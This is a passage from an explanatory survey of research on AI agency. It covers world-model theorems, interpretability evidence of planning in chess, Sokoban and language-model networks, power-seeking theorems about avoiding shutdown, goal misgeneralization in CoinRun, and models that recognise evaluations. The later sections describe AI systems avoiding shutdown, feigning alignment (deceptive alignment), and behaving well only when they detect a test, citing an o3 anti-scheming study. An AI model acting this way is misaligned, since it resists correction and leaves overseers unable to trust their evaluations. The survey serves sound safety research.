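Agents with limited competence or fairly short goals may do well without learning about rare events, including disastrous ones. For example, if an outcome happens once in a hundred attempts, an agent with ten attempts should always bet that it won't happen, so an estimate of its probability based on those bets will be 0.

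The theorem also gives no useful limit for agents that care only about the next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, and both turn on a light with the same probability. Either choice is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's choice. More generally, such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each immediate goal, much like the regulator that keeps the valve shut.

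### When the environment changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem in which the environment varies instead of the goal. If an agent has low regret (it falls only slightly short of the best possible result) across a large enough family of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what affects what.

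A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot covers its load when the pavement is wet. As long as only rain wets the pavement, the robot can treat wet pavement as a sign of rain. If someone starts hosing the pavement on dry days, the robot needs to know that rain wets the pavement and that wet pavement doesn't cause rain in order to adapt correctly. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

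This result complements Kenton and colleagues' test, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. A system that adapted well to a rich enough set of changes would also have to contain causal knowledge. For both the test and this result, it matters how the system learns about a change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that both world-model theorems treat the task or environment as a known input to the agent. An agent that has only its own experience must instead hold that information in its memory.

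### Extracting models in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their 2025 result in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and then queried them with goals of different depths. They used a simpler version of the method that compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

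| Steps of experience | Average error, goal depth 10 | Average error, goal depth 50 | Average error, goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely improved the models recovered from agents with little experience, presumably because those agents had little accurate knowledge to reveal. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered fairly accurate models when average regret was low.

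These agents learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the method can recover a model that an agent has. It isn't evidence that an agent trained without such a model ends up with one. The theorem supports that claim, but a real agent may not meet its assumptions.

### Agents that guess and agents that can't see

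The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half. This limit makes sense because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, without knowing anything about the door.

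Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough to estimate the probability that the door opens. A perfectly competent robot would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row (0.34) than on it failing to open once (0.30), but would rather bet on one failure than on four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

More surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. With no deadline, a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as it needs to, so its chance of success depends only on its first choice of button. Cifuentes acknowledges that this first choice involves the only real "reasoning", and that the robot could achieve its goal without ever finding out that it had. He adds that the result might fail if speed mattered. It does fail for some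 goals that refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the agent can pursue such goals optimally without knowing any of the underlying probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids part of this oddity by having agents bet on future observations. Suppose a robot sees someone put a key into one of two identical drawers and close it. To bet well later on whether opening the left drawer will reveal the key, the robot needs to remember which drawer the key went into. Nayebi proves that if an agent's average regret over many such bets is low, its memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

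Nayebi also requires low average regret instead of competence on every goal. This requirement is easier to meet and to measure, but his limit on the error no longer shrinks to zero as the goals get longer. If average regret is 0.04, the limit stays above 0.04. That seems unavoidable, because an agent can have low average regret and still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

A robot could know the transition probabilities perfectly and still not know what would have happened on a particular occasion. For example, two doors that each open half the time might always open on the same occasions or always on opposite ones. Each door's probabilities are the same in both cases, so a robot that knows only these probabilities can't work out whether the right door would have opened when the left one didn't. Nayebi proves that his results don't generally recover this kind of knowledge.

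One of Nayebi's results comes closer to showing that success requires a single structure. If two agents' regret shrinks towards zero and neither keeps unnecessary distinctions, they must divide situations in the same way, apart from the labels. The result covers only distinctions that the tasks test, and it constrains what the agents represent, not which algorithm they use. A lookup table can distinguish the two drawers as well as a planner can.

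### A model without a search

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and calls world modelling a crucial missing piece in research on language-model agents. Within its assumptions, the theorem supports the first claim, but it does not show that agents need a separate world-model component, because the policy of a competent enough agent already contains the model. This is easy to miss because people use the term "world model" broadly. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

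Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The robot at the door could get its answers in at least three ways. It could simulate many series of pushes and compare the results. It could multiply 0.7 by 10 and press green whenever k is at least 7. Or it could store a list of 11 answers, red for k from 0 to 6 and green from 7 to 10. An observer could infer the same probability from any of the three, but only the first involves anything like a search.

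The list would work for a whole environment too. With 20 states and five actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, so storing 11 answers for each takes 22,000 entries. Another 400 entries could specify how the agent gets from any state to any other. This list would pass every test the extraction method needs at ten attempts per transition, and it would contain a world model in the theorem's sense.

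A defender of the structural idea could reply that such a table handles only the questions on its list. This is a good reply, because Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no table could keep covering them all as depth increases. An agent competent at every goal would need to work out new answers from what it knew. Planning with a world model is an obvious way to do this, but nobody has proved that it is the only compact one.

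We can learn even less from the theorems about an agent's own objective. The observer supplies the goal and has to assume that the agent pursues it competently. This is the reverse of inferring a goal from behaviour, where an observer usually needs to know how the environment works. Richens and colleagues show that one can assume only that the agent acts competently given its own beliefs, and the same method recovers those beliefs. It could reveal that the maze agent mistakes every red object for a door, but only if the agent accepts the goals that the observer gives it. Two robots could contain equally accurate models and answer every question about the door in the same way, but behave very differently once nobody was giving them goals.

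## What has been found inside trained networks

The theorems about world models do not settle whether a capable agent searches for its answers or gets them some other way. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks to find out. Before they had much evidence, they argued about what training was likely to produce.

### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues saw reason to expect search because training is biased towards simple models, and a short search program can replace a long list of responses. Such a program can also work out, while it runs, which features of its surroundings matter, so it needs less built-in information.

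*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that this argument counts the length of a program but ignores how much computation it takes to run. The exhaustive program is shorter than the table of 256 answers, but it has to check eight values every time, while the table needs one lookup. Programmers accept the extra computation because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Someone who trains a neural network fixes the amount of computation and memory in advance, and training then adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answers within those limits. A search would use computation that could have gone into a better policy, so the result, according to the essay, might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

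The objection is weaker where there are few regularities to exploit. In mazes with random layouts, for example, rules of thumb don't help much, and according to the essay, training might produce a search there. The argument also covers only search, so training could still produce something that steers towards a goal without searching, as a thermostat does.

One commenter defended the role of simplicity differently, arguing that many settings of a network's parameters produce the same simple behaviour, so training from a random setting is more likely to end at a simple behaviour than a complicated one. The essay's author replied with the example of a model that is a square grid of numbers. For almost any random grid, no description of what it does is shorter than the grid itself, so the bias towards short descriptions is tiny. Neither argument establishes what happens in a real network, because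 both depend on which behaviours we count as the same.

The participants also meant different things by "search". In the essay, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. John Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. A person who solves a hard problem mostly by analogy, and evaluates only a few dozen possibilities, is searching in Wentworth's sense but barely in the essay's. The objection that search takes too much computation is strong against a program that tries millions of options, but much weaker if learned rules of thumb narrow the search to a few. Another commenter expected training to produce this narrower kind of search.

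### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of getting an answer. A direct optimizer computes each answer from scratch, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of continuations from the current position and picks the best move. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved examples to go straight from a situation to an answer. The learning takes a lot of computation, but it is done once and makes each later answer quick to compute.

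The exhaustive program is a direct optimizer, and the table of 256 answers is about the simplest amortized version of it. Unlike the table, a neural network also answers in situations that weren't among its examples, though only as well as it generalizes. A direct optimizer can handle an unfamiliar situation by computing for longer, and may then do something quite unlike anything it did before.

Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo used learned estimates to guide its tree search, and people seem to mix habit with planning.

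In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that forms inside a network being trained as an amortized optimizer. According to the essay, this is possible but difficult in a network that passes information once through a fixed number of layers, because search needs repetition and branching. A language model can get around this limit by writing text and then reading it back. Networks that run the same layers repeatedly are another natural place to look for search.

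### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to run gradient descent internally. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A network could guess that the answer is w × 3 and improve w by gradient descent. If w starts at 0 and each step adds 0.1 × Σ x(y − wx), w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the answer goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and approaches 6. The network's parameters don't change, because w exists only in its temporary activity.

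Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that would carry out a step of gradient descent, and found that small transformers trained on regression problems learned something very similar. The evidence that these trained transformers carry out such steps comes mainly from this comparison.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe such a transformer as optimizing a regression error but deny that this is agentic behaviour. That seems right, because the routine can reduce its error only by changing its own estimate, as Flint's program does when it looks for √2, and nothing in it favours one state of the outside world over another. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, note that research of this kind used models trained for the purpose, on tasks that one simple algorithm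 can solve. They wanted to know what a network learns when its developers are only trying to make it play well.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. On its own, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Leela's developers trained the network to imitate the moves that a tree search preferred, so it is an amortized version of a direct optimizer. The network might have learned only what good moves look like, or it might also have learned to look ahead.

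Researchers have two main ways to investigate what is inside a trained network. One is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict something, such as a future move in a game, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The other, called an intervention, is to change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes too.

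Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before choosing the first move.

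The researchers made a small change to each board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activity at one square from the changed board into its calculation for the original. In the tenth of 15 layers, copying the activity at the square where the third move ends had an average effect that would reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The average effect for the most influential other square on each board, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move ends, would reduce it only to about 37%.

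They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a copy of the network with random parameters.

The interventions are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves. But the researchers chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it. They also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela does consider several lines, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does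 so varies a lot between positions.

Even if a network contains look-ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks and then a quiet rook move, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice. These preferences resemble increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb.

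In other puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer, but Leela ultimately chose a different one. Selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Leela usually replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. Yet in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after Leela's move.

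Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. They then changed the network's activity to counteract its preference for safe play, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. The network therefore uses both look-ahead and rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb sometimes determine its move. Someone who knew only that Leela looked ahead would predict the wrong move in these positions.

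### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. A type of agent called a DRC plays well, though its developers didn't build in a model of the game or a planning procedure. It runs the same three layers three times before each move, which gives it the kind of repetition that a search needs.

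Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes predicted this far more accurately from the agent's internal activity than from the picture of the board alone. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate.

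Next, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' patterns to the agent's activity to make it plan the long route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the agent's own route, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. In the first layer, steering a box's route worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns. The plans clearly influence what the agent does. It is less certain that the agent also evaluates them, because they inferred this from examples in which the agent seemed to drop a blocked route for a better one.

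Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their results show that a successful probe isn't enough to establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. A probe for the agent's own future directions scored 72.3 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, but changing the activity it read changed the agent's action as intended only 7.1% of the time. For the directions of boxes, the score was 86.4 and the intervention worked 49.3% of the time. The agent's plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

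The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at other times. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. This is good evidence that the agent walks in circles to gain time for planning.

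Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the agent didn't search.

In 2025 an overlapping team examined the same network's connections in more detail and came to a different view. The network stores 96 grids of numbers laid out like the board. In some of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The plan forms as follows:

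1. The network marks the beginnings of paths next to boxes and the ends of paths next to targets.
2. Its connections extend these pieces square by square, preferring to go straight and turning when something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

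Interventions support this account. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path grids chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes. Normally the network soon settled on one, but when they cut the connections between the competing directions, both routes remained active. They found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

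Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They point to its planning process and to what they call a learned measure of value, the strength of the numbers along a path. This value differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because the numbers don't get smaller as a path gets longer. The agent still tends to take short routes, because the two ends of a short path meet sooner and that path gets established first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

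### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight language model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, so it could choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it.

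To tell which, the researchers used a second network to describe the model's activity as a combination of up to 30 million features, some of which correspond to particular words. According to Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

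In a test on 25 poems, adding the features for another word at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. In another test, on a single poem, the researchers suppressed the planned words and added a different one at each position, which had an effect only at the line break. This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

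Planning is also unusually easy to test in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an extensive search of small models for similar groups of features related to computer code and cooking, which found none that would allow the same test. The models may still plan in those areas in a way this method can't detect.

Jacopin tried the rhyme test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In six of seven combinations of model and features, the intervention worked only at the last position before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it worked one position earlier. Even at those positions, the effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations. When he intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change.

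Jacopin had chosen features by the words they make a model more likely to write, so he could have missed a plan in some other form. He therefore also ran a test without features, replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These models seem to choose a rhyme only when they reach it, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had appeared to plan. Jacopin thinks this limits where the original finding holds but does not refute it.

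Model size may explain the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes at the line break to look for information about the coming rhyme. Among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it found a clear effect only in the largest of each family. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), interventions at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 open models, some with only 1 billion parameters, but it looks for a representation of the rhyming sound, which a model could have without having chosen a word.

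Planning a line also involves choosing the words in between so that they lead to the rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* gives a clear, small example of this kind of choice. Some models have features for a word such as "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing these features changes what they write. The same study finds that even large models seldom plan far ahead when writing whole couplets.

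*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested the words in between more directly. The researchers first made a model write towards a new rhyme. Then they stopped intervening and gave it the line it had written, minus its last word, to finish. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when they gave it the original words. So the words in between had shifted somewhat towards the new rhyme, but in most cases not enough to prevent the old one.

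### How the findings fit the 2019 definition

The findings meet the three conditions of the 2019 definition to different degrees.

| System | Kind of evidence | Generates options | Scores them | Represents an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers that do regression | Comparison with gradient descent | Yes, successive estimates | Indirectly, through the slope of the error | Arguably, in the rule for each step |
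| Leela | Probes and interventions | Future moves, and several sequences according to Cruz | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sokoban agent | Probes and interventions | Yes, pieces of paths | Yes, if the strength of a path counts as a score | Arguably, in the marked targets and path strengths |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a rhyme | Interventions | Candidate words | Not shown | A chosen word, but no known objective function |
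| Larger open models writing a rhyme | Probes and interventions | A coming rhyme | Not shown | Not shown |

The transformers that do regression nearly meet the whole definition, although their inner routine has no goal in the outside world. The Sokoban agent is a better example of what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because it selects among courses of action and carries one out.

Whether the agent fully qualifies depends on what counts as a score. A path can win because its numbers are higher, but it can also win because its two ends met first. In the second case, the network selects the shorter path without representing shortness as good. Nobody has found a part of the network that adds up the value of a finished plan. A strict reader could therefore say that the agent generates plans and settles conflicts between them but has no explicit objective. Barnett's test was whether someone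 could easily extract the objective. The agent does fairly well by that standard because researchers can read its targets and intended paths directly from the grids.

For Leela and the language models, "not shown" is weak evidence that scoring is absent. In 2024, researchers looked for a representation of value in the Sokoban network and didn't find one, but a year later a closer study of the same network found a plausible candidate. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, while Leela has 109 million and the smallest language model Jacopin tested has about 600 million.

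## Which description predicts dangerous behaviour

Some trained networks plan, at least when playing Sokoban and writing some rhymes, but predicting harm may not require knowing this. If a program sets a drug pump wrongly, the patient suffers the same injury whether the program searched for the setting or looked it up. Harm comes through a system's effects, so the behavioural view seems well suited to predicting it.

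In the discussion of Barnett's argument against the term "mesa-optimizer", the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the risk without mentioning search. He said a system's capabilities might generalize to new situations while its objective does not, where the "objective" is one that somebody attributes to the system under Dennett's intentional stance. The red planner and the red follower both fit this description, because each can find its way around the new maze but goes to the red ball instead of the blue door.

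Hubinger and colleagues describe the danger in nearly the same words, but they are writing about systems that search. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in their sense, but he still expected the problem to arise in those systems.

Shah's statement depends only on an objective and a degree of effectiveness, the two things that matter on the behavioural view. It doesn't specify what the wrong objective would be, or how often training would produce one. Alexander Turner and several co-authors tried to work out what a capable agent would probably do even if nobody knew its objective.

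### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. One shuts it down, and the other keeps it running and lets it choose among three other outcomes. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat shutdown and each of the three other outcomes as equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. Shutdown ranks highest in one case out of four. In the other three, an agent that picks its best available outcome will avoid shutdown, even if it places no value on its own survival.

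The same argument works without probabilities. Any utility function that ranks shutdown first yields three that rank something else first, one for each swap of shutdown's score with that of A, B or C. If the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown comes first in only 6.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend this argument to agents that move through a series of states and collect a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

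power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the agent's present state, and V*(s) is the most reward it can collect from that state onwards. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step's reward counts relative to the previous step's. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the present state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

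If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice among three lasting outcomes has a power of 3/4, because that is the average of the best of three draws.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those open to it in another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Here, "most" means that of all the ways to reassign a reward function's values to different states, at least as many favour the first state as the second. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more futures open is also optimal for most reward functions. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so agents that maximize their average reward tend to avoid it.

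The proof concerns what an optimal policy does, and such a policy could come from a search, a formula or a table. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

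One of their examples is a rule for the video game Pac-Man that has no goal. It reads a number from 1 to 6. If the number is 1, Pac-Man walks into a ghost and dies. Otherwise he escapes, so five of the six settings keep him alive. More generally, if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* counterparts of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. The result doesn't apply to a rule that sends Pac-Man into the ghost at every setting, because changing the number doesn't change what happens.

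Effectiveness matters here because a weak training method can't be retargeted very far. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are rare, a learning algorithm called DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it seek something in the next one. An algorithm that explores better, such as Go-Explore, can probably learn to do so. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

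### What the counting leaves out

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. Real systems rarely meet these conditions, although the researchers expect their main conclusions to generalize. They also acknowledge that they don't formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense will take power away from others. Keeping options open can even make an agent careful. In a room with a vase, their result suggests that optimal policies tend not to smash the vase right away, because that would leave fewer options.

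Designers also try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. Suppose training makes shutdown the agent's best outcome 70% of the time, and makes A, B and C best 10% of the time each. Avoiding shutdown is then optimal only 30% of the time, although the buttons and outcomes haven't changed. The no-free-lunch theorem has a similar limitation because it averages over all objectives.

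The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of what arguments for catastrophe require, which is that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown establishes much less. Money helps people achieve almost any goal, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too.

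In his most inventive objection, he imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with nine harmless states, together called Dreamland, in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the same counting argument predicts that most agents will go there. If the prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would regard all nine states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

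This is a strong objection to inferring a probability from the number of states. Armstrong's example of the two printers showed the same weakness in optimization power. A defender could reply that real agents care about outcomes in the world, and that many more of these are possible if the agent keeps running. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents value that the theorem doesn't establish.

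Thorstad also questions what we can learn about an agent from rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, many more of the rearrangements describe a criminal, but the chance that he commits a crime hardly changes.

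He is right about this, but his reasons for expecting capable systems to acquire decent values are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not. This answer shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do given the opportunity.

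Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this may not help much with prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, if one option leads to a choice between A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, neither gives more power for every goal. But an option that lets the agent bring about *any* outcome is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the cases that worry people most, than for agents with modest opportunities.

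Turner later criticized his own project in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and he blames the belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. He came to think that a reward changes the network during training but doesn't specify what the trained network will pursue. The theorems are still true, but he no longer accepts the inference from a claim about most reward functions to one about most trained systems, which depends on how training turns rewards into behaviour.

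### The coin at the end of the level

Early experiments with simple game-playing agents showed how far an agent's behaviour can diverge from what it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

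They also built the maze of keys and chests that Barnett had imagined. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Barnett had predicted that a network with almost no search could behave like this, and these agents were simple networks that pass information straight from input to output.

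These results support Shah's way of stating the risk. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that this kind of failure can occur without it. They define the failure by behaviour, using Orseau and colleagues' method for deciding whether a system looks more like an agent or a device. On a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and about 7% to a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. An outside observer could therefore distinguish a capable agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent policy.

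More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin without any rewards in the new levels, though it kept learning in them.

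All these remedies require someone to realise that the coin's position might matter. That is easy in a game with one coin, but other ambiguities are harder to anticipate. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, a preference for yellow things would have earned the same reward as a preference for lines.

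"Reach the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards throughout training, so whatever made the agent choose one over the other must have been inside it. This supports the mechanistic view, but inspecting the agent could also have led to the wrong prediction. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them.

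When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although someone who took these estimates as its objective would have expected it to stop. Looking inside an agent helps us predict its behaviour only if we know which parts produce that behaviour.

### Systems that recognise a test

The CoinRun agent's mistake became obvious as soon as someone moved the coin. A more capable system might recognise that it was being tested, behave well for that reason, and behave differently elsewhere. In an extreme version of this, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to act as if it had the right one.

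Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 10% of them. In real use, it will misbehave 50% of the time, assuming it never mistakes real situations for tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

On the full behavioural view, a model's behaviour includes what it would do in real use, so the model isn't a counterexample. But testers who have to find out in advance what it would do still have a serious problem. They would need either tests that the model couldn't recognise or some other kind of evidence.

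Language models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This is good evidence that models had the ability by 2025, but weaker evidence that they use it unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

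In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

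The researchers discovered this by reading what the models wrote before acting. Written reasoning is an output, so a defender of the behavioural view can use it too. Unlike a list of successes, it gives evidence about why the model behaved well. It can also mislead, since a model could recognise a test without writing that it had.

### Searching for a hidden objective

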